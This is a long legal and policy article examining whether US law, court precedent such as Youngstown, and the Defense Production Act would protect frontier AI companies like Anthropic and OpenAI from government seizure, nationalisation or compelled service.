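# Can the rule of law and government restraint protect frontier AI companies from nationalisation or seizure?

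## What seizing an AI company would mean and why some expect it

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent company, are American. Private investors own them, and their managers decide what to train, whom to sell it to and when to release it. Since 2024 a number of writers, investors and executives have predicted that governments will take over these decisions, and perhaps the companies too, as the models become more useful to armies and more dangerous in the wrong hands. The usual answer is that a country with a constitution, working courts and a habit of leaving business alone does not take over companies in this way. People use the word "nationalisation" for several different acts, which need to be distinguished before anyone can judge that answer.

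### One company, taken piece by piece

In the strict sense, nationalisation transfers a company's ownership to the state, with or without payment. Expropriation occurs when a state takes any private property against the owner's will, so it includes nationalisations that the owners resist. In a seizure, the state takes possession or control of a company or its assets by order. It need not take ownership, and may later hand them back. In soft nationalisation, state control grows through contracts, orders, ownership stakes and rules while the company stays formally private. Regulation sets limits and leaves the company to make its own decisions within them.

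Take an imagined company, Larkfield, with one leading model, two data centres, some thousands of shareholders, seven directors and 900 staff.

If Congress passes an act that moves all of Larkfield's shares to the Treasury, that is nationalisation, and it is also expropriation if the shareholders object. If officials leave the shares alone but take over the data centres under an order and run the army's work there for a year, that is a seizure, and Larkfield keeps its title and gets its buildings back. A milder order would leave Larkfield's own engineers in charge but require them to do the army's jobs first, so the state would direct the data centres without possessing them.

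The model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a stranger case. Anyone with a copy can run the model. If the state takes a copy, Larkfield loses only its exclusivity. The state could also forbid Larkfield to release the model, which takes nothing from the company but may strip the weights of most of their commercial value. The state can't do either of these things to a steel mill, which is partly why old cases about seized factories are a poor guide to AI companies.

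To control the board, the state might install its own directors or hold a golden share, which carries a veto or appointment rights out of proportion to its economic value. Shareholders would still receive dividends but would lose control over decisions. The staff are the only part of Larkfield that a state cannot own. It can demand security clearances, move the researchers to a guarded building and make leaving difficult, but they may still resign, leaving the state with a model it could run but perhaps not improve.

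Regulation can be extensive without amounting to any of this. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has suggested that AI companies could be treated like telephone and internet providers, where "the government basically says how the providers can do business", as quoted in Claw Times. A price cap on every provider is regulation, whereas giving an official a say over Larkfield's next training run is soft nationalisation. People will disagree about what to call many of the cases in between, but a rule that applies to only one company, or that an official can rewrite at will, is closer to soft nationalisation.

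### Control without ownership

A share normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, and a state may want only one of these. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes ownership with almost no control. A public fund would hold the stake, with its votes capped or suspended, and the government would gain no special power over what the models output. A defence ministry wants control without ownership. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in the Cairo Review, defines the issue as who has custody of the models, who has authority over their release, who has access to them and who makes the final decision about their use. On this view, taking formal possession of a company is the most extreme of many forms of state control.

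The American defence industry already works this way. Aschenbrenner (2024) points out in *Situational Awareness* that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. Boeing can sell civilian jets to anyone it likes, but it can sell stealth fighters only to the government.

Control without ownership is also cheaper, because an owner takes on the company's losses. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that project a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone. A government with a veto over OpenAI's releases would bear none of that loss. It may also have no use for the rest of the business. In a discussion beneath *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an essay about how the US government would come to control AI companies, one of its authors wrote that the government probably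 cares about a few things, such as cybersecurity, weapons and keeping the technology from China, and could get what it wants on those with little or no ownership.

This matters for any company that relies on the law, because the best-known legal protections cover property. They protect Larkfield's ownership of its buildings and shares much better than they protect its freedom to decide what to do with its model.

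### Law and restraint

Either the rule of law or government restraint could stop an official who wants Larkfield's weights. Under the rule of law, the state acts only under authority that courts can test, so the official has to cite a statute or a constitutional power, and a judge can rule that it does not cover the seizure. Government restraint applies when the official has the power but declines to use it, perhaps because the researchers would leave.

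Government restraint and legal limits on government power look alike from outside, since in both cases nobody seizes anything. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The review is voluntary, and The Cairo Review notes that the order rejects any licensing regime. Companies would see the same request whether the president had the power to demand more and held back, or lacked that power.

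Government restraint can end overnight, without notice or a hearing, because an official changes his mind or a new one takes office. Law is slower to change, but it doesn't guarantee that a company stays private. Congress could take Larkfield without violating the rule of law if it passed a clear statute and paid the shareholders in full.

### Who has predicted it, and why

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the most influential forecast in June 2024. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of people. His essay calls it "The Project". He thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would quickly follow AGI and matter so much in war that a lead of months might be decisive. He gave several reasons why a private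 company could not stay in charge. A private firm, he argued, could not provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became that service's first priority. No government would leave a chief executive in sole command of such a weapon. Safety decisions, such as whether to delay a training run by three months while a rival catches up, would have to be made too fast and on too little evidence for an ordinary regulator.

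He compared the change of mind he expected to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to closing the country and spending trillions of dollars. But he wrote that the Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". He thought it more likely that the companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. They would then work with the Department of Defense (which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) much as Boeing does.

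In the essay, Aschenbrenner treats the rule of law as a reason to trust the state with superintelligence, citing the constitution, the courts and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders. He says these checks have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He does not discuss whether the same courts would protect the companies from the state.

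*Soft Nationalization* was in part a reply to him. It agrees that national security will draw the government in, but argues that nothing like a new Manhattan Project will result. The industry had already taken in more than $1 trillion of private money. Several of the companies were worth over $1 trillion each and had AI laboratories closely integrated with the rest of their business. American politicians also mostly believed that competition kept the country ahead. The government would therefore use policy levers one after another as events seemed to demand, with full nationalisation as a last resort. The paper describes thirteen sets of these levers, including resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, government approval for large training runs, customer blacklists, and state-appointed directors, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

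One reader of the essay objected that the obstacles it lists are those that protect a normal technology. If the government became truly frightened of superintelligence, the reader wrote, it would find a way round the legal and economic difficulties, and the result would be full nationalisation or something hard to tell from it. The authors replied that politicians would probably need three to five years to become that frightened, and would try milder measures in the meantime. This reply addresses timing but leaves open whether the legal obstacles would weaken as the fear grows.

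Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, expects domestic politics to lead to nationalisation. In March 2026 he told a technology conference that an industry which takes away white-collar jobs and also refuses to work with the military should expect the state to take it over. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, reports him saying that left and right would unite behind that demand. By June he was saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", and that he had been warning other executives for six months. That month he also told CNBC, according to Gizmodo, that full nationalisation was probably coming and would become the mainstream position of the left. In September, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning*, he gave a reason why the companies themselves might want it, which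 was that without clear federal rules they could face unlimited claims for the damage their systems cause. Prior (2026), in *Palantir (NASDAQ*, reports him suggesting that big AI firms might beg Washington to nationalise them instead of going public, though Anthropic listed its shares two months later.

Karp has an interest in AI companies cooperating with the Pentagon, because Palantir builds its defence products on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, and is worse off when those companies fall out with the Pentagon. His warning that the state will take over disobedient AI companies also encourages them to obey. The route to nationalisation he describes still deserves separate attention from Aschenbrenner's, because voters who want a company nationalised can elect a Congress that makes it lawful.

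*What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (Wong and Shroff, 2026), an article in The Atlantic, brought the subject to a general audience in April 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president give defence orders priority, during the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. Fortune's AI editor, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, speculated that carrying out the threat would have been "a sort of soft nationalization". Wong and Shroff reported that administration officials discussed the DPA more after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to mount cyberattacks at the level of elite state hackers, and that lawyers for the biggest AI firms were paying attention. They thought full nationalisation was very unlikely but more federal control was likely.

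### What has come about so far

Aschenbrenner has been right about the mood in Washington. He wrote that it would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as the autonomous hacking of critical systems. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance was still mocking "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. By May 2026, after Mythos, Platformer was running the headline *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Aschenbrenner's institutional predictions have not come true so far, though his deadline is still a year or two away. As of December 2026 the companies have not merged, Congress has not voted trillions for a national AI effort, and no core team of researchers has moved to a secret site.

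The gradual version of the prediction has been more accurate so far. Besides the voluntary review, the government in June 2026 ordered a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The government believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review concludes that officials, cloud providers and the company more or less improvised the decision, without a settled answer on who had authority to make it. In early August the administration said it had finished the framework for reviewing new models but, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not disclose its contents. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask for answers about the oversight, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called unpredictable and opaque.

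Some of this success was easy to achieve, because *Soft Nationalization* lists thirteen sets of levers, from reporting duties to full control of the board, and almost anything a government does will match one of them. Its claims about what was improbable are a better test, and the reasoning behind them looks weaker. It argued that nationalising such an industry would take "a massive ideological shift" in a country committed to free markets. Within two years a Republican president was saying publicly that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Taking a stake is far short of nationalisation, and the essay includes buying shares among its levers, so the forecast still stands. But the political reluctance it relied on to rule out anything more looks weaker than it did in 2024.

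The Cairo Review judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation but that soft nationalisation is under way. It expects the government first to seek information about new models, then to seek a say over their training and release, and then to bring selected models into classified work. It sees outright takeover as a serious option only if these steps fall short or in a crisis. It names four events that could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

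Four motives lie behind these forecasts, and each would give a government reason to take over a different part of a company like Larkfield. For *security*, which means keeping a military advantage and stopping spies, it would want control of the weights and the staff. To prevent *misuse* by criminals or terrorists, it would want control over the decision to release. For *wealth*, it would want shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A *rescue* would bring in the whole company, including its debts. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for this. (The second author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, calls for a takeover without a rescue, and its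 subtitle proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

### The case for relying on law and restraint

Someone can accept that all these motives exist and still think the companies are safe, because they expect law and habit to keep the motives in check. This argument has six premises, which the following sections test against statutes, past seizures and the events of 2025 and 2026.

1. **Seizure needs legal authority.** A president cannot take a company by announcing it. Some statute or constitutional power has to allow it.
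2. **Owners must be paid.** The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation, usually market value, when the government takes private property. For a frontier AI company that is an enormous sum.
3. **Law also limits milder pressure.** Orders, blacklists and bans on release need authority too, so a government cannot squeeze out of a company what it may not take.
4. **Courts act in time, and officials obey them.**
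5. **Promises bind.** Contracts, statutes and company charters can commit a government, including one that did not make the promise.
6. **Governments hold back.** Even with the power in hand, they leave the companies alone because seizure would cost them too much.

The premises depend on one another. A rule against unauthorised seizure does little to protect Larkfield if the court rules a month after officials have copied the weights. Nor does a right to payment help much if the government never takes anything that a court would call property. If Congress had voted to take a company and pay for it, only restraint could still help the company.

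## Whether a president can seize a company without Congress

The premise that a seizure needs legal authority rests largely on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no power to take over the country's steel mills, even though American troops fighting in Korea needed the steel. Lawyers for a seized AI company would cite the decision, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests because the six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Earlier presidents had also taken over dozens of businesses, and the Supreme Court had not stopped them.

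### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on new contracts, and the union gave notice of a strike when the old ones expired on 31 December. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union put off its strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the union accepted the board's recommendations but the companies rejected them, so the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

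The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let Truman ask a court to halt a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. He did not use it, and his lawyers later argued that the union had already waited 99 days. He also refused to let the companies raise their prices enough to settle, because he thought the increases would wreck his controls on inflation. On the night of 8 April he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the mills and run them.

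Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States, and the order allowed the companies to go on paying dividends. But Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on 21 April, saying that Congress could reject what he had done, but Congress took no action.

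The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the seizure while the lawsuit continued, but the court of appeals suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and upheld the injunction on 2 June, by six votes to three. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers began a strike that shut them down for 53 days, although he had told Congress that a shutdown was unthinkable.

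### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let presidents take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act as it then stood, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

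That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority for the seizure. Black accepted that a commander in chief has broad powers where armies are fighting, but thought taking private property to keep factories open was a job for lawmakers. The president's duty to carry out the laws did not help Truman either, because he was carrying out his own policy. Black wrote that Congress could have authorised everything in the order, and that it held this power "in both good and bad times".

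Black's opinion contains no exception for emergencies, but only he and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority, according to Louis Fisher's encyclopedia article on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. If the whole majority had adopted Black's reasoning, a company could be nearly certain that no president could lawfully seize it without a statute. Douglas argued that because the Constitution requires payment for a seizure and only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise a seizure or ratify one afterwards.

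Justices Felix Frankfurter and Harold Burton relied more on what Congress had done in 1947. While drafting the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had considered letting presidents seize strike-bound plants, and the House had rejected the idea by more than three to one. Frankfurter declined to say what a president could do if Congress had passed no relevant law, or if the seizure was short and ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark did not join Black's opinion. He believed the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, and he voted against Truman only because Congress had laid down procedures for this kind of crisis and Truman had not followed them.

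Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by two colleagues. The war had already cost more than 108,000 casualties, and the steel companies had not disputed officials' sworn statements that a stoppage would cut weapons production. Vinson listed earlier presidents who had acted first and later won the support of Congress and the courts. He argued that the majority had reduced the president to a messenger boy, and that Truman had only kept the mills running until Congress could decide and had promised to accept its decision.

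Four of the nine justices in *Youngstown*, Clark and the three dissenters, thought a president could sometimes act in an emergency without a statute. Frankfurter and Burton left the possibility open. A president's lawyers could therefore argue that the holding is narrower than Black's opinion suggests.

### Jackson's categories and three orders against an AI company

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which later judges have relied on. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the Court's most enduring framework for judging executive authority. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had publicly defended the seizure of a Californian aircraft plant in June 1941. When Truman's lawyers cited that seizure, he said the case differed on its facts and that his past advocacy should not bind him as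 a judge.

Jackson thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the president seize any data centre running a model that fails a defined safety test, and he uses it against Larkfield, the imagined company from the previous section. Larkfield could argue that its model passed the test, or that the law itself is unconstitutional. Jackson warned that anyone challenging a seizure Congress had authorised would carry a heavy burden of persuasion.

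Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president and Congress may share authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Suppose criminals use Larkfield's model to shut down hospitals, no statute deals with model weights, and the president sends marshals to take the servers that hold them. Jackson expected the outcome of such a case to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory, so Larkfield's lawyers could give the company little assurance that a court would block the seizure.

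The president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He then has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. If Congress votes down a bill to allow takeovers of AI companies and the president seizes Larkfield a month later, he can win in court only by showing that Congress has no say over the ownership of a business, which would be very hard.

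Much of a real lawsuit would be about which description fits. Jackson classed the steel seizure as contrary to the will of Congress, only partly because of the 1947 vote. Congress had also passed three sets of rules on obtaining defence supplies and dealing with strikes, and Truman had used none of them to justify the seizure. Larkfield's lawyers would make the same argument about the hospital case: Congress has passed laws on taking property for national defence, and the president bypassed them. The government's lawyers would reply that those laws concern factories that fail to fill orders, and that Congress has never considered model weights. An article in Lawfare about the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic says that the Defense Production Act's compulsion powers are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI safeguards. That makes it harder for a president to claim that Congress has authorised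 a seizure, but easier to claim that Congress has not ruled one out.

The unusual nature of model weights matters less here than elsewhere in the law, because Black and Jackson were concerned with who may decide on a seizure, whatever the property. Their reasoning would apply to an order for Larkfield to hand over a copy of its weights as well as to an order for marshals to occupy its buildings.

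### Seizures that went ahead

President Woodrow Wilson seized the railroads under a 1916 act of Congress that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. He issued the proclamation on 26 December 1917, the government took control two days later, and in March 1918 Congress passed a further act on how to run the lines. The owners got them back after 26 months, on 1 March 1920, more than a year after the fighting had stopped. When North Dakota objected to federal control of local railway rates, the Supreme Court held in *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919) that the federal government had full possession and control, including the power to set those rates.

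On the same day, 2 June 1919, the Court decided *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota*. Congress had allowed the president to take over telephone lines during the war whenever he thought it necessary for national security. The justices held that it was for the executive to judge whether conditions justified the takeover and whether the president's motives were proper. If Congress named an AI company in such a law, judges would check that the law existed but would probably not ask whether the president really needed the company.

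The seizures of the Second World War had a more mixed legal basis. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen in labour disputes alone, mostly of firms that made war materials. Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act to cover such cases in June 1943. Frankfurter examined the twelve seizures that Roosevelt had made before then. Three had the support of existing law and six came after Congress had declared war. The other three, made between June and December 1941, resembled Truman's, but Frankfurter did not think that three could establish a presidential power. Vinson saw in the same history a practice that Congress and the courts had accepted. He could cite a federal judge in Kentucky who had upheld a seizure in 1944 and thought it proper with or without a statute.

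Montgomery Ward was a strange target for seizure because it was mainly a retailer. It sold clothes, furniture and farm equipment by mail and through more than 600 stores, and its three factories made less than 2% of what it sold. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes. On 25 April 1944 Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the company's Chicago premises, citing the Constitution, the laws and his position as commander in chief. In a statement that the American Presidency Project reproduces, he condemned "strikes by employers against their Government". Two days later Avery refused to leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out of the building. Newspapers across the country put a photograph of it on their front pages.

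About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. Avery went on managing much of the business by telephone. According to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), the government returned the company to private management on 9 May, two weeks after the order, and the first lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether Roosevelt had acted lawfully. Avery still refused to obey the board. On 27 December Roosevelt ordered a second seizure, this time of properties in several cities, and the government kept them until 18 October 1945.

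The legal argument was about the word "production" in the War Labor Disputes Act, which covered any "plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war. Attorney General Francis Biddle had advised Roosevelt that this included Montgomery Ward, and that the president's constitutional powers were enough even if it did not. In the Northern District of Illinois' *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), Judge Sullivan rejected both arguments but suspended his judgment during the appeal, so the government stayed in possession. The Seventh Circuit reversed him in June 1945 in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). It applied a definition of "production" from an earlier labour statute, which included handling and transporting goods, and so found that Congress had authorised the seizure. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case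 only after the government had returned the stores. It then set aside the appeal ruling and ordered the case dismissed as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide.

That ruling therefore binds no one, but it is still worrying evidence for AI companies of how judges behave in a large war. If a court will stretch a statute about factories to cover a department store, a president who cannot claim inherent power to seize a company may not need it. A judge might also find that a data centre "produces" something, and so falls under such a statute.

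### Reading consent into silence

Truman told Congress twice about the steel seizure, but the majority did not treat Congress's silence as consent. The Supreme Court was readier to do so in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets in the United States. American companies with claims against Iran obtained court attachments, which are legal holds on a debtor's property. The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to lift those holds, end the lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it more than $3 million, challenged the presidential orders that cancelled its attachments and suspended its claim.

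Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, wrote the opinion. He found that a 1977 statute on emergency economic powers allowed the president to cancel the attachments and transfer the assets. He found no statute that allowed the president to suspend the claims, but the Court upheld that order too, because Congress had given presidents wide discretion in related laws. Congress had also long known that presidents settled citizens' claims against foreign governments, had set up procedures for this, and had not objected to this settlement. Rehnquist added that presidential acts more often fall somewhere on a spectrum, from clearly authorised by Congress to clearly forbidden, than fit neatly into one of Jackson's categories.

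This lets a president's lawyers argue the hospital case without a statute that mentions seizing an AI model. They can collect laws on related subjects, add earlier interventions that Congress knew about and tolerated, and say that together these amount to permission.

The argument may not get them far. Presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments since 1799, and Rehnquist stressed that his ruling was narrow. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court again described the claims cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances. The company Dames & Moore also still had a tribunal where it could pursue its money. Taking over an American company is a domestic matter with no comparable tradition behind it. In *Youngstown* Frankfurter said a practice could add to presidential power only if it was systematic, unbroken, known to Congress and "never before questioned". Federal intervention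 in the release of AI models is recent, and five senators have already complained about how the administration handles it. Still, each new intervention that passes without protest would strengthen the president's case a little, which gives companies and members of Congress a reason to object on the record even to small ones.

### Whether a real emergency would change the answer

Some people think that none of this would matter if the danger were great enough. Writing as someone who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, jhallard assumes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. If Congress rewrites the law, the seizure has the authority that *Youngstown* requires. It is less clear whether a president could rely on emergency powers alone. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic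 at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) expects shareholders to argue that the president needed approval from Congress and that the emergency was not extreme enough to act without it. But he thinks a government might take that risk in the right emergency. A decade after *Youngstown*, Biddle also doubted that the decision would restrain presidents in future wars, because he thought the steel dispute belonged to "the cooler issues of peace", unlike the crisis he had faced in 1944.

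Six justices ruled against Truman even though the country was at war and his defence secretary had sworn that a stoppage would quickly curtail weapons production. The long shutdown that followed also gives later judges some reason to doubt a president who says the country cannot wait for Congress.

This is a good reply for emergencies that develop slowly. The steel strike was foreseeable for months, and Frankfurter assumed that industrial crises give Congress enough warning to legislate. The theft of a model, or an attack carried out with one, might give only a few hours' warning. Truman's lawyers also disclaimed relying on the powers that come with a declared war, and Congress had already rejected the remedy he chose. A president would have a better chance than Truman if he could point to an attack already under way, limited the seizure to 30 days and provided that it would lapse unless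 Congress approved. Frankfurter expressly left open whether a seizure of that kind would be lawful. Congress might also approve a seizure afterwards, as it did when Abraham Lincoln seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington at the start of the Civil War.

A time limit on a seizure would protect an AI company much less than it protects a steelmaker, which gets back the same mill. Thirty days would be ample time for officials to copy Larkfield's weights, so the company might still lose its most valuable secret under the kind of order that a president could best defend in court.

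In less extreme circumstances, a president who wants an AI company's profits, or who is angry that it will not work with the military, cannot lawfully take it on his own authority if the owners object. This limit depends on their objection. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's recent share purchases, which it had so far made with the companies' consent.

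Jackson thought that presidents did not need an inherent power to seize property, because Congress could grant emergency powers quickly and had often done so. In 1939 the attorney general listed 99 emergency or wartime powers that Congress had already granted by statute. A president who can find a statutory power that fits an AI company does not have to challenge *Youngstown*.

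## What existing statutes let the US government compel

Officials who wanted something from an AI company would probably try the Defense Production Act (DPA) first, as Hegseth did when he threatened Anthropic. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The original act had seven titles, which let the president prioritise defence orders, requisition property, fix wages and prices, and control consumer credit, among other things (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023).

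Title II of the DPA let the president requisition equipment or facilities needed for defence, but only if the need was urgent, no other source could meet it, and he had tried every other way of getting them on fair terms. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953 and repealed it in 2009, so the DPA no longer contains a general power to take possession of property. A president who used the rest of the Act to seize Larkfield's data centres would be claiming a power that Congress has withdrawn.

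Three titles remain. Title I covers priority orders and allocation, Title III covers finance, and Title VII covers information-gathering and various other matters.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done more than 50 times. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the defence bill of December 2025 extended the Act to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026, according to the law's text in the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law on 2 September, so the Act was in force when President Trump invoked it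 on 22 October. As of 5 December, most of it is due to expire in six days unless Congress extends it again.

A lapse in the Act would help an AI company only a little. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that during a lapse, agencies could not award new priority contracts but could arguably keep placing priority orders under some existing ones. Congress can also backdate a renewal, as it did in August 1991, when it revived the Act with effect from its expiry in October 1990.

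In October, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to fund fuel production. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reports that he formally found shortfalls in energy production to be a risk to national defence. The Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, says up to $150 million will go to production, storage and logistics at refineries. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise industries they favour. If that definition covers petrol prices, an AI company would struggle to argue that it excludes a model able to break into military networks.

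### Money and information

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments, and install equipment in private factories. It compels nobody, so Larkfield could turn down the offer. If it accepted, it might run its model on government-owned chips in its own building. The sums could be large. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

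President Joe Biden used Title VII to order AI developers to report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The government has since rescinded the order, but the Title VII power remains, and it includes inspecting a company's premises and property. An official might try to stretch that power to take a copy of Larkfield's weights, though a power to inspect something is a weak basis for keeping it.

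Another part of Title VII lets competing firms make agreements with government approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence. Trump made a finding in those terms in a memorandum to Hegseth on 11 June 2026, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes. If AI companies "voluntarily" pooled their work, as Aschenbrenner expected, this section could give them some legal protection. It is one of the few sections that do not expire.

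### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act's powers to compel companies are in Title I. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. He may also decide who gets a company's goods, services or use of its facilities, and on what conditions, if he judges that national defence calls for it. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay.

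The allocation clause is broad enough to worry any company that owns data centres. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the Act seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control, and suggests that a truly socialist president could make use of it. Read literally, the clause would let a president assign most of Larkfield's computing capacity to the army for a year, while Larkfield still owned its data centres and kept its staff.

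But presidents have rarely gone so far. During the Korean War, the government used the clause to ration metals such as aluminium and copper, and during the Covid pandemic it redirected medical supplies. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have said little about its limits.

The text of Title I sets two limits. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing serious disruption. The power to demand priority also excludes employment contracts, so an order that bound Larkfield could not make its researchers stay.

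A House bill would add a third limit by allowing Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service noted in August that the Senate had no matching bill. The new condition would not be hard to meet, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

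### Three demands on an AI developer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned contract terms that barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the government's legal case grew weaker as its demand moved from a product the company already sold towards one it would have to create.

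If the army ordered Larkfield's existing model and demanded priority over other customers, this would be an ordinary use of Title I. Agencies regularly place such orders, including for software, and Larkfield would have almost no basis for objecting. The army would pay Larkfield for the work, and Larkfield's commercial customers would get slower service or none.

The army might instead want the same model without the contractual limits on its use. Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand in the real dispute, and he set out a respectable argument for each side. The government would argue that the weights and capabilities are the same and only the terms of sale differ. It could also point to the allocation clause, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, and that the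 government is therefore ordering a new product.

The regulations support both sides. A company may refuse a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the DPA applies to AI, said that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government. If Larkfield had ever sold its model to another customer without limits, it could hardly claim that no such product existed.

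The government would have a weaker legal case if the army ordered Larkfield to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Title I does not clearly let the president order one. Baker noted that some agencies think it does, but argued that Congress should have said so plainly if it meant that. The regulations generally let companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining.

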